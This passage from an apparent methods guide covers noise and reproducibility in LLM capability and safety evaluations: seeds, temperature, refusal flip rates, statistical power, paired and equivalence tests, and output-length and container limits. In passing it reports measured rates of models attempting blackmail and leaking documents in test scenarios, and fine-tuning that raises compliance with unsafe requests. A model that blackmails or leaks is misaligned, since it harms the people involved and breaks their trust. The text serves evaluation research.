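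FP32 would remove most of this variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and calculating in FP32. This used a third less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. They recommend FP32 for a single greedy run and, for teams with enough computing power, several sampled runs reported with error bars.

The second recommendation may surprise people who choose T=0 for reproducibility, but an average over many sampled runs can be easier for a second team to match than one greedy run. On AIME'24 at BF16, the first model's greedy accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across set-ups. When the researchers sampled at temperature 0.7, averages of 16 runs varied by 1.7 points between set-ups, and averages of 64 runs by 0.4. The sampled test used six set-ups instead of twelve, so the comparison isn't exact, but the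 gap is wide.

### Refusals that flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often seeds and temperature change a model's decision to refuse. The figures here are from the October 2026 revision. Larsen put 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models with roughly 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request counts as flipped if its five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

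| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rises from 7.8% at T=0 to 19.4% at T=1.0. The row for T=0 works as a control because seeds can't affect greedy decoding, so any flips there come from rounding or from the grader, Claude. Larsen compared the texts and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same response in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. For 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical, Claude still gave them different labels, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at T=0 came from the grader. Larsen had not set a temperature for Claude, so it ran at the service's default of 1.0. A replication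 should keep the grader's temperature the same.

Many flips are between refusal and partial help rather than full compliance. Across all 20 responses per request, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. That falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Flips were also more common on some subjects than others. Larsen used keywords to class 112 requests as copyright-related, such as requests to reproduce a protected text. For 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Two safety evaluations with different shares of copyright requests could therefore show very different sensitivity to temperature on the same model.

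The rate of full compliance was lowest at T=1.0, at 3.0%, even though flips had increased. Larsen suspects that the text at this temperature was less coherent and didn't really engage with the request. A team that measured only compliance might call the model safer at high temperature, even though its answers had become harder to predict.

Larsen also tested how often a single response matches the majority label of five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, graded by Llama 3.1 70B, it matched 98.7% of the time at T=0 and 90.3% at T=1.0. Larsen concludes that one response per request is enough under greedy decoding, which is right if the goal is to measure what the model does under greedy decoding. But the model in the two-token example would give the same response every time at T=0 and show 0% for a behaviour that users at T=1 see in a quarter of their attempts. Users can also try again. Among the pairs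 of model and request where Larsen saw at least one compliant response, the median number of attempts needed to get one was two.

### Sampling seeds and training seeds

The seeds in Larsen's study are sampling seeds, which affect the choice of tokens but don't change the model. Training also uses seeds. When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), the training seed typically sets the order of the examples and the random starting values of any weights the developer adds, so a different training seed produces a different model.

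*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the source of the repeated safety runs described earlier, also measured this kind of variation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets with all safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination five times with different seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. A further series, in which the Llama model trained on its own answers, brought the total to 150 fine-tuned copies. The researchers gave each copy the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and recorded the share it fulfilled.

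In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes on one dataset fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. The main finding held for every seed, with fine-tuning on the human-written answers making the models much more likely to fulfil unsafe requests.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with capability scores. The study at first compared training recipes on a 1,000-item benchmark without checking how much a recipe's score varied between training runs. Retraining with new seeds produced variation about twice as large as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of test items. The study used greedy decoding and attributed all the spread to training. Rounding may have contributed a little, but the rounding effects that Yuan and colleagues measured on a 500-item test were much smaller than this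 spread.

A second team that evaluates the original fine-tuned weights is testing the same model, so only the sampling seeds differ. If it retrains from the published recipe instead, it is testing a new model, and its score will differ because of both the training seeds and the sampling seeds. If the original team kept its weights, the second team can evaluate them first to find out how much of a gap comes from retraining.

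The Canadian researchers advise changing only one variable at a time, but say this can be harder than it sounds. If a team trains for the same number of passes on two datasets of different sizes, the model trained on the larger one also goes through more training steps. The researchers avoided this by cutting the larger dataset to 14,624 examples, the size of the smaller one.

### One agent slowed by temperature, another unaffected

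The Canadian study also compared T=0 with T=0.7, averaging over the five training seeds. The fine-tuned Llama models always fulfilled more unsafe requests at the higher temperature. However, the ranges for individual seeds overlapped so much that a team with a single trained model might have found the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for the Mistral models.

A group of government institutes got the same kind of split result with agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the third joint testing exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. The exercise aimed to find out which settings change the results of agent tests. It took place in July 2025, and the network has published none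 since, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The baseline was temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to the command line and Python. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, trying temperatures of 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15, other prompts, a larger token limit and fewer tools. The prompt tests ran at temperature 1.0, so the institutes compared them with a baseline at 1.0 instead of 0.7.

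Of these settings, only temperature had a significant effect, and only on Model E. On Intercode, as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score fell by about 39%, and the number of different commands it sent to its tools rose by about 142%. Model F's success rate did not change significantly. The statistical model that fitted the data best included an interaction between temperature and language model.

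The summary at the end of the cybersecurity chapter gives the reverse, with Model F declining and Model E largely unaffected, and UK AISI's web page about the results, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats this. The statistical analysis, the success rates by temperature and the counts of tool commands all indicate that Model E declined, so the summary almost certainly swaps the two labels, and anyone who used it to choose a temperature would have tuned the wrong model.

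In the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, South Korea's institute tested a large closed model at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each. The average share of tasks the model handled safely did not change significantly under either of two grader models. The model's behavior on individual tasks may still have changed, since opposite changes on different tasks would cancel out in the average. Results on a single task often vary even at one temperature. In the cybersecurity baseline at 0.7, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others.

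### Whether equal temperature means equal randomness

Setting the same temperature for two models, as teams usually do when comparing them, may not be enough to control this factor. Temperature divides the scores, so the probabilities depend on the gap between scores relative to T. A model with scores of 4 and 2 for the two tokens refuses 88% of the time at T=1. A model with scores of 2 and 1 needs T=0.5 to refuse as often. Training doesn't ensure that two models have gaps of the same size, so at T=1 one can be far more random than the other.

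Larsen's results look like an example. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same flip rate at T=0 (4.9% and 5.1%), but at T=1.0 Llama's was nearly double Gemma's. The simplest explanation is that Llama's top choices on these requests were closer together in probability. Larsen had turned off top-p and top-k sampling, so they can't account for the difference.

Those settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the two-token example at T=0.3, refusal has a 97% probability. If the engine applies temperature first and then a top-p of 0.95, refusal alone reaches the threshold, and the 3% chance of compliance becomes zero. Two runs of the same model at the same temperature can therefore differ in randomness.

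This may be what happened in the joint exercise. Model E ran with a top-p of 1 and no top-k, which excludes no tokens, while Model F ran with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Seah and colleagues suggest that these limits reduced Model F's sensitivity to temperature. This is a reasonable guess, but the exercise can't confirm it because the model changed along with the limits. Running Model F again with a top-p of 1 and no top-k, at temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, would test the guess. If its score then fell as the temperature rose, the limits had been preventing that drop.

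Seah and colleagues recommend trying several temperatures on a few tasks and using the best one for each model in the full evaluation. This suits a team measuring the best each model can do. In a replication, though, the chosen temperature may differ from the one the original team used, which would add a change. The replication should first use the original temperature, top-p and top-k, and treat any other setting as a separate experiment.

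Safety claims require tests at more than one temperature, because users may be able to choose their own. The Canadian researchers recommend testing at every setting available to users, including extreme combinations. Testing at T=0, T=1 and the developer's default would cover much of that range and would take three times as much compute as testing one setting. Some hosted services don't accept a temperature, and a team using one can only record that it had no control over the setting.

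## Telling a real difference from run-to-run variation

Even when only one factor changes, results vary from run to run, and with few runs that variation can be larger than the effect. Suppose a team runs a scenario 100 times with the original prompt and 100 times with one sentence changed. The model takes the harmful action 20 times in the first set and 28 times in the second. The comparison has no confound, but the new sentence may still have had no effect.

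### The standard error

Each run either counts as harmful or doesn't, so a set of runs behaves like tosses of a biased coin. If the true rate is *p*, the share of harmful runs in a set of *n* will usually miss *p* by a little. The standard error is the typical size of that miss:

*SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]*

With a true rate of *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 100, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of sets of that size will have an observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 12% and 28%.

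A difference between two rates is noisier than either rate, because both can miss:

*SE of the difference = √[p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂]*

With both rates near 20% and 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between them is 5.7 points. Two sets of runs with identical configurations will differ by up to 11 points (1.96 × 5.7) about 95% of the time, so chance could easily explain the team's 8-point gap.

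The same arithmetic supports some of the earlier results and weakens others. The permissive sentences raised Ministral 8B's blackmail rate from 18% to 68%, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 38 to 62 points. GPT-4.1 attempted blackmail in 80% of Anthropic's runs and 91% of the later researchers' runs, and the interval for that gap runs from about 1 to 21 points. The two set-ups probably did produce different rates for GPT-4.1, but the difference could be trivial or large.

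The formula fails when a behaviour never occurs, because it gives a standard error of zero. A better rule is that zero events in *n* runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 / *n*. The four Claude models that attempted no blackmail in 20 runs each could have true rates as high as 14%.

### Power

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of runs each condition needs is then

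*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

For a 5-percentage-point change from a rate near 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 runs per condition. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many runs.

| Runs per condition | Standard error of the difference | Gap that chance can explain | Change detected with 80% power |
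|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | up to 11.1 | 15.8 |
| 300 | 3.3 | up to 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | up to 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.9 | up to 1.8 | 2.5 |

A team with 100 runs per condition would detect a true 5-point effect only about one time in seven. When it did, the measured gap would be at least 11 points, more than twice the true effect. If teams mostly publish significant results, small published effects will tend to be exaggerated, and a larger replication will find a smaller effect even if it copies the configuration exactly.

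Kaplan (2026) gives a possible example in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on harmful medical advice and measured how often it turned down offers of extra resources or influence. A preliminary run on a few questions showed a fall of about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. With a larger set of new questions, the fall was 12 points. Kaplan expected some shrinkage, having chosen this behaviour for further study because it moved so much in the preliminary run.

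### Items and samples

Chance enters a score in two ways. The team tested one set of items out of the many it could have written, and the model gave one response to each item out of the many it could have given. If a team tests *n* items and collects *K* responses to each, then

*variance of the score = (item variance + sampling variance / K) / n*

Here the variance of the score is the square of its standard error. Item variance is how much the true rate differs between items, and sampling variance is how much the model's responses to a single item differ.

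*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) shows how much uncertainty item variance alone can cause. Beyer and colleagues found that commonly used sets of harmful requests have only 100 to 500 items, and that researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40. If a model that always answers a given request the same way responds harmfully to 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its rate on similar requests runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Repeating the run wouldn't narrow that interval. Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, since models in use do vary their answers and real users' requests differ from those in the benchmark.

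Small test sets can also leave a release decision to chance. If the developer with a 5% limit gets twelve harmful responses to its 300 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. If it gets eighteen, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 9%. Both ranges include the limit, so the developer can't tell from either result whether the true rate is above it.

Beyer and colleagues also argue for small sets of requests. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries per request, so large sets would put the research beyond many academic groups. Fifty requests were enough to show that one kind of attack almost always succeeds. This is a good argument when the effect is large, but not when a team wants to know whether a changed setting moved a harm rate by 3 points.

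A hundred runs of the blackmail scenario are a hundred samples of a single item, so the standard errors above measure only how precisely the team knows the rate in that scenario. More runs wouldn't show how the model behaves in other scenarios. The variance between items is probably large, since the instructions that cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate by 59 points cut its rate of leaking documents by only 21.

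Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where a model's true chance of answering an item correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The variance from sampling responses is then twice the variance in that chance across items. With 300 items and one response each, the standard error is 2.9 points. Four responses per item lower it to 2.0, and even unlimited responses would only lower it to 1.7. One response to each of 1,200 different items, the same total as four responses to each of 300, gives 1.4.

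Adding new items is better than running each item more times when the claim is about a whole class of requests and the items are easy to write. More runs per item are better when the team can't add items or the claim is about the existing ones, and they are necessary for rare behaviours. A replication normally needs more runs, because new items would change a second variable. A team that wants more items can add them to both its baseline and its changed run, and still report the original items separately.

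Repeated responses to one item are not independent evidence about the whole class, so a team can't treat 30 items with ten responses each as 300 items. The same applies to related items. When Miller grouped the 9,622 questions in a reading test by the 588 passages they were about, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Kaplan asked 30 questions in six wordings each and counted them as 30 questions, not 180.

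Lowering the temperature to reduce the noise doesn't solve the problem either. In Miller's example, greedy decoding removes the sampling variance but triples the variance between items, because every item now scores either 0% or 100%. A single run is therefore no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps.

### Paired comparison

When both conditions use the same items, the team can compare the responses item by item. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, but this affects both conditions alike, so it cancels out when the team calculates the difference between them.

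Suppose a team sends 300 requests under two prompts and counts 60 harmful responses (20%) under the first and 75 (25%) under the second. Treated as two separate samples, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, and chance could explain it. Now suppose the team compares the verdicts for each request. It finds that 18 requests went from safe to harmful, 3 went from harmful to safe, and the other 279 did not change. Only the 21 that changed contribute to the uncertainty:

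*SE = √[(share of items that changed − gap²) / n] = √[(0.07 − 0.0025) / 300] = 1.5 points*

The 95% interval for the gap now runs from 2 to 8 points, which excludes zero. The responses and the two totals are the same as before.

Pairing reduces the standard error only if the two conditions tend to give the same result on the same request. If responses to 60 requests had changed from safe to harmful and responses to 45 had changed from harmful to safe, about what two unrelated runs would produce, the gap would still be 5 points and the standard error would be 3.4 again.

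Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much pairing and repeated runs help on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If the analysis ignores the pairing, two typical models at around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many responses per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that sampling usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of items does. Repeated runs can therefore help a lot in a one-change comparison on fixed items, more than you would expect from Miller's example for a single score.

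A paired test requires a record of which response belongs to which item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the results of 5,000 items in each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could only compare averages from three runs per condition. Linked records would have allowed a paired test with no further model calls. A replicating team can pair its results with the original ones only if the original team published results for each item. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does the calculations for paired and grouped items.

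### The noise floor

These formulas account only for the randomness included in their assumptions. Scores can also vary because of rounding on a shared server, a grader that gives different verdicts on the same text, or tools that time out. A team can measure the total variation by running the baseline several times and comparing the scores. The spread of those scores is the noise floor, and a smaller gap between the baseline and a changed setup is not evidence of an effect.

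Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation in coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and the one each model's developer recommends) ten times, for 60,000 agent runs in total. The highest and lowest of the ten scores for each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run of each agent, and this variation alone could produce differences that large.

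Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in scores. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, and 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the text diverged after 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

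These standard deviations are smaller than the formula for a proportion predicts. For DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of the tasks in one scaffold, the formula gives 2.1 points, but the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.0. The formula includes variation from the choice of the 500 tasks, whereas all ten runs used the same tasks. The smaller figure is right for judging whether a rerun on the same tasks matches the original, but it understates the uncertainty in a claim about coding ability in general.

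Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. A 1-point improvement takes 36, or 36,000 task attempts to compare two agents. Large effects need far fewer runs. Changing the temperature from 1.0 to 0 in the same scaffold lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points, which a few runs would have shown.

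Kaplan's safety study ran a baseline-against-baseline test on all forty model versions by asking each one the questions about extra resources twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was significant in two of the forty cases, as a 5% false-alarm rate predicts. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the grader, so adding questions would have reduced it more than improving the grader. The study also tested 35 harmful requests, but with so few it could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points. On these requests, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, a drop Kaplan could not distinguish from chance.

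The baseline runs should vary in the same ways as the comparison. If the changed run happens on another day or server, one of the baseline runs should too. Otherwise the noise floor will leave out variation between days and servers.

Testing a condition that cannot have an effect can also expose software bugs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, included a faster way of generating text in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. The acceptance rule does not change the output probabilities, apart from rounding, so any real difference in quality must come from a bug. During development, this check revealed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

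### "No significant difference"

A replication that finds no significant difference from the original has not necessarily confirmed it. Suppose the original found harmful behaviour in 20 of 100 runs and the replication finds it in 25 of 100. The gap is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from −7 to +17 points, so the rate could have nearly doubled. Small replications pass this test most easily. With ten runs on each side and rates near 20%, the gap would have to reach about 35 points to be significant.

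An equivalence test assumes that there is a meaningful difference and looks for evidence against it. The team chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant, and then tests whether the true difference is below the positive margin and whether it is above the negative margin, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. In practice, the team computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence if the whole interval lies between the two margins.

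With 100 runs per condition and rates near 20%, the 90% interval extends 9 points on either side of the observed gap. Such a study could not establish equivalence within ±5 points even if the two scores were identical. A team needs about 1,100 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is no true difference.

Pairing also reduces the number of items needed to show that two models score about the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many items are needed to show that a compressed model, whose weights take up less memory, scores within 2 points of the original. For the knowledge test MMLU, Singh gives 2,164 items with pairing and 7,727 without. Both figures are too low for the stated 80% power. When the true difference is zero, the test can fail at either end of the margin, but Singh's formula accounts for only one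 end, so the real power is about 60%. The paired test needs about 3,000 items to reach 80%. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none of them came with a margin set in advance.

A team has to set its equivalence margin before seeing the data, because afterward it can always find one that its result fits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins derived from the data "exclusion bounds", which rule out effects above a certain size but do not establish equivalence. In the safety study, Kaplan had planned around a margin of ±5 points but acknowledges not fixing it before the measurements. In the study of faster generation, Kaplan fixed the margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits each met that margin, but storing them in 3 bits did not.

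The margin should depend on what the score is for. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, and repeated the test at 3 and 7 points. In a safety evaluation with a harm rate of 2%, a 5-point margin would count a rise to 6% as no change. The margin must also be smaller than the effect the team wants to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a 5-point margin although a 5-point effect would have mattered, and acknowledges that an effect of about that size could still pass the test.

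A difference can be statistically significant and still lie inside the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found all 12 models it tested equivalent in the two languages, although four of them had significant gaps of up to 4.8 points. A replicating team should therefore report the interval and the margin together, since "significant" or "not significant" alone doesn't show whether a difference is within the margin.

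Two averages can also be equivalent even when results for individual items or models differ a lot. Singh compared compressed and original models on 1,707 combinations of model and test. In 145 of them the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* set an equivalence margin of ±2 points in advance, and its multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test on average across the models. The paper describes that result as misleading because scaffolds moved individual models in opposite directions. A team that wants to claim that each model's behaviour stays the same has to run the test on each model, with enough runs for each.

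## Limits on output length, time and memory

If a limit stops the model too early on a tenth of the items, it will have much the same effect in every rerun, so two teams with different limits can keep getting different results no matter how many times they run the evaluation.

### Responses that stop before the answer

A model normally ends a response by producing a special end token. A response is truncated if it reaches the generation cap first, and the truncation rate is the share of truncated responses.

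Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the cap's effect by changing only the cap. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using greedy decoding.

| Generation cap | Correct | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

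The model writes out its working before it gives the final number, so a short cap on output length can cut off the answer the grader needs. A team would report that the model solves about half the problems with a cap of 256 tokens and 93% with a cap of 1,024. Leaving the cap unset can cause the same problem, because some inference engines then apply a short default.

A truncated response can still be scored as correct. At 256 tokens only 40.8% of the responses finished, but 51.55% counted as correct. At least a tenth of all the responses must therefore have hit the cap and still earned credit, probably because the model had already stated its answer and was still writing. Truncation can have almost no effect on tests with short answers. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same greedy responses from five models, and every verdict was the same at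 40 tokens as at 256. On one test, 248 of Gemma 4 26B's 348 responses hit the shortest cap, yet 84 were correct at either length. A high truncation rate is a good reason to rerun with a larger cap, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

### One set of responses, two harm rates

In a safety evaluation the cap can move the score in either direction, depending on the grader. Suppose a team saves 300 complete responses to harmful requests, none longer than 1,024 tokens. It grades them in full, then grades only the first 256 tokens of each. The responses fall into four groups:

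- 210 refuse in the first sentence.
- 30 give harmful instructions straight away.
- 36 open with warnings and background, and reach the instructions only after token 256.
- 24 discuss the subject at length and decline only after token 256.

| What the grader counts as harmful | First 256 tokens | Full responses |
|---|---|---|
| Usable instructions | 10% (30) | 22% (66) |
| Anything without a refusal | 30% (90) | 22% (66) |

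Both graders give the full responses a score of 22%. On the shortened responses, the grader that checks for instructions misses the 36 responses whose instructions come after the cutoff, and its score falls to 10%. The grader that checks for refusals also counts the 24 responses whose refusals come after the cutoff, and its score rises to 30%. A reader who saw only the scores of 10% and 22% might conclude that they came from two models, one about twice as dangerous as the other, although both scores describe the same 300 responses.

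Researchers can also measure the effect of a cap by cutting saved responses. One run at the largest cap gives the score at every smaller one, and the comparison has no sampling noise because both scores come from the same text. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of models on coding tasks, let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 250,000 tokens, then treated any response that reached 128,000 as cut off to get its score at the lower cap. The model scored 3.2 points higher with the larger cap. The method doesn't work if the model adapts to its limit, as an agent might when its prompt includes the number of tokens remaining.

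Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a standard test of attacks that try to get harmful output from models. They found that the number of tokens the model generated could change the attacks' measured success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not used a common length, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between those papers effectively meaningless.

The 30% applies to the graders those papers used, which searched responses for particular phrases. If such a grader counts every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, extra text can only lower the success rate, because it may add a refusal phrase but can't remove one. Mazeika and colleagues trained a new classifier, intended to be less sensitive to length, and fixed the output length at 512 tokens so that the success rate would have settled.

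Output length can affect the verdict even with a better grader. HarmBench's rules exclude vague or very short examples of a harmful behaviour, so a cap that leaves only the opening line can make a harmful response look harmless. A clear attempt counts even if its code has errors, so losing the end of a long script may not change the verdict. Mazeika and colleagues also tested graders on responses that begin with a refusal and then comply. Their classifier got 96% of these right, against 45% for an older check for refusals. No grader can judge such a response correctly if the cap cuts it off before the model starts to comply.

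A replication of HarmBench should keep its limit of 512 output tokens. But that limit suited models that start answering immediately, and many current models would still be reasoning at token 512.

### Hidden reasoning and empty responses

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and hosted services often hide that text from the user. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and the output limit covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. A response can therefore hit the limit before the user sees any text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, almost 50 times HarmBench's output length.

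Verma tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for the answer. The model still scored 8.4%, presumably because the software found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that 93.3% of Qwen3-4B's responses hit a cap of 2,048 tokens. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 31.9% with that cap and 62.4% with a cap of about 8,000.

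Even a large token limit can be too small for a harder test. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), eight models had a limit of 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of responses hit the limit on MATH-500, but on the harder AIME problems, 7–11% did for the four reasoning models and 0.3–7% for the others. A team that checked truncation only on MATH-500 would have thought the limit safe and then put the reasoning models at a disadvantage on AIME.

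In a safety evaluation, an empty response can receive any verdict, depending on the grader, and some software may record it as a refusal. A blank response doesn't show whether the model refused or was cut off. In the coding study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned no code for nine tasks, and six of those were safety refusals rather than truncations. OpenAI's service marks a truncated response as "incomplete" and gives the reason, so a team that saves that field can tell truncations from refusals. Truncated responses need their own category, separate from refusal and compliance.

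The grader can also run out of tokens. A team that wants only a number from its grader may well set a very low token cap to save money. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used three reasoning models as safety graders with a cap of 16 tokens, and none of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts because their hidden reasoning used up all 16. The software treated a blank response as "unsafe", but the paper notes that the opposite default would have let every harmful input through.

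Changing how much a model reasons also changes how often it hits the cap. OpenAI's models have a reasoning effort setting whose default differs between models. If a team raises the effort but keeps the cap, it makes a bundled change, because the model reasons more and has less room to answer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested GPT-5 on binary addition, first with reasoning disabled and then at medium effort. With reasoning, 3% to 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. Truncation was most common on middle-sized problems, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew longer. Someone who saw only the scores might have looked for the cause in the model rather than the cap.

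The researchers counted responses that hit the cap as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised the normalised accuracy by up to 0.58 at some sizes, but would not have changed the overall grade for any task. Counting them as wrong penalises the model for the cap, but leaving them out probably removes the problems that needed the most work.

A team can instead calculate how much the truncated responses could matter. *CleanScore* (2026) compared models' scores on public questions with their scores on fresh versions, using a cap of 320 tokens. The researchers then assumed that the truncated responses were right or wrong in whichever way would distort the comparison most. The widest of the resulting ranges, from −24.5 to +25.8 points, was too wide to support a conclusion, so they raised the cap to 768. Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 71% to 93%, and its truncation rate fell from 29.8% to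 zero. But the researchers had also replaced the software that extracts the final answer, so the 22-point gain combines the effects of both changes. Running the old software on the new responses would separate the two effects.

Rerunning only the truncated responses with a higher length cap biases the results unless the team uses greedy decoding. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are too long for the original cap, and the team samples each of those again. Only about 20% of the new samples will be long, so long responses will make up about 4% of the final set instead of 20%. The team should either resample every response or have the engine continue the truncated ones from where they stopped.

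Verma recommends reporting each score with the output length cap, the spread of response lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap and the engine's stopping conditions. To choose a cap, a team can raise it on a small set of separate items until almost no responses hit it and the score stops rising. That cap applies only to the model, task, prompt format and reasoning mode tested.

### Tokens, attempts and time for agents

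An agent works in many steps, so it usually has a total token budget and a time limit for the task as well as a cap on each response. A team that copies a token budget needs to know whether the budget counts only the text the model writes or also the text it rereads at every step, which can be much longer. An agent that is stopped early fails the task in a capability test, but in a safety test it can look harmless because it never reached the harmful action.

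The number of attempts matters too if a team reports the share of tasks solved at least once. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

A time limit makes the score depend on the speed of the server. If the hosting service is slow, the agent completes fewer steps in the same time. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates on its coding tests vary with the time of day and suspects traffic on the service is the reason, but it hasn't measured the effect.

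### Processors and memory

When agents write and run code, evaluation software usually gives each task a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of the machine's processors and memory. One setting guarantees the container a minimum share, and another sets the limit above which the system kills it. If the system kills the container partway through a task, the agent usually fails that task.

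Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic guaranteed each container that amount but also capped it there, so a brief spike in memory use could kill the container. The leaderboard used another provider's system, which let containers exceed the amount temporarily. Both teams could truthfully have reported using the recommended resources, even though they applied the limits differently.

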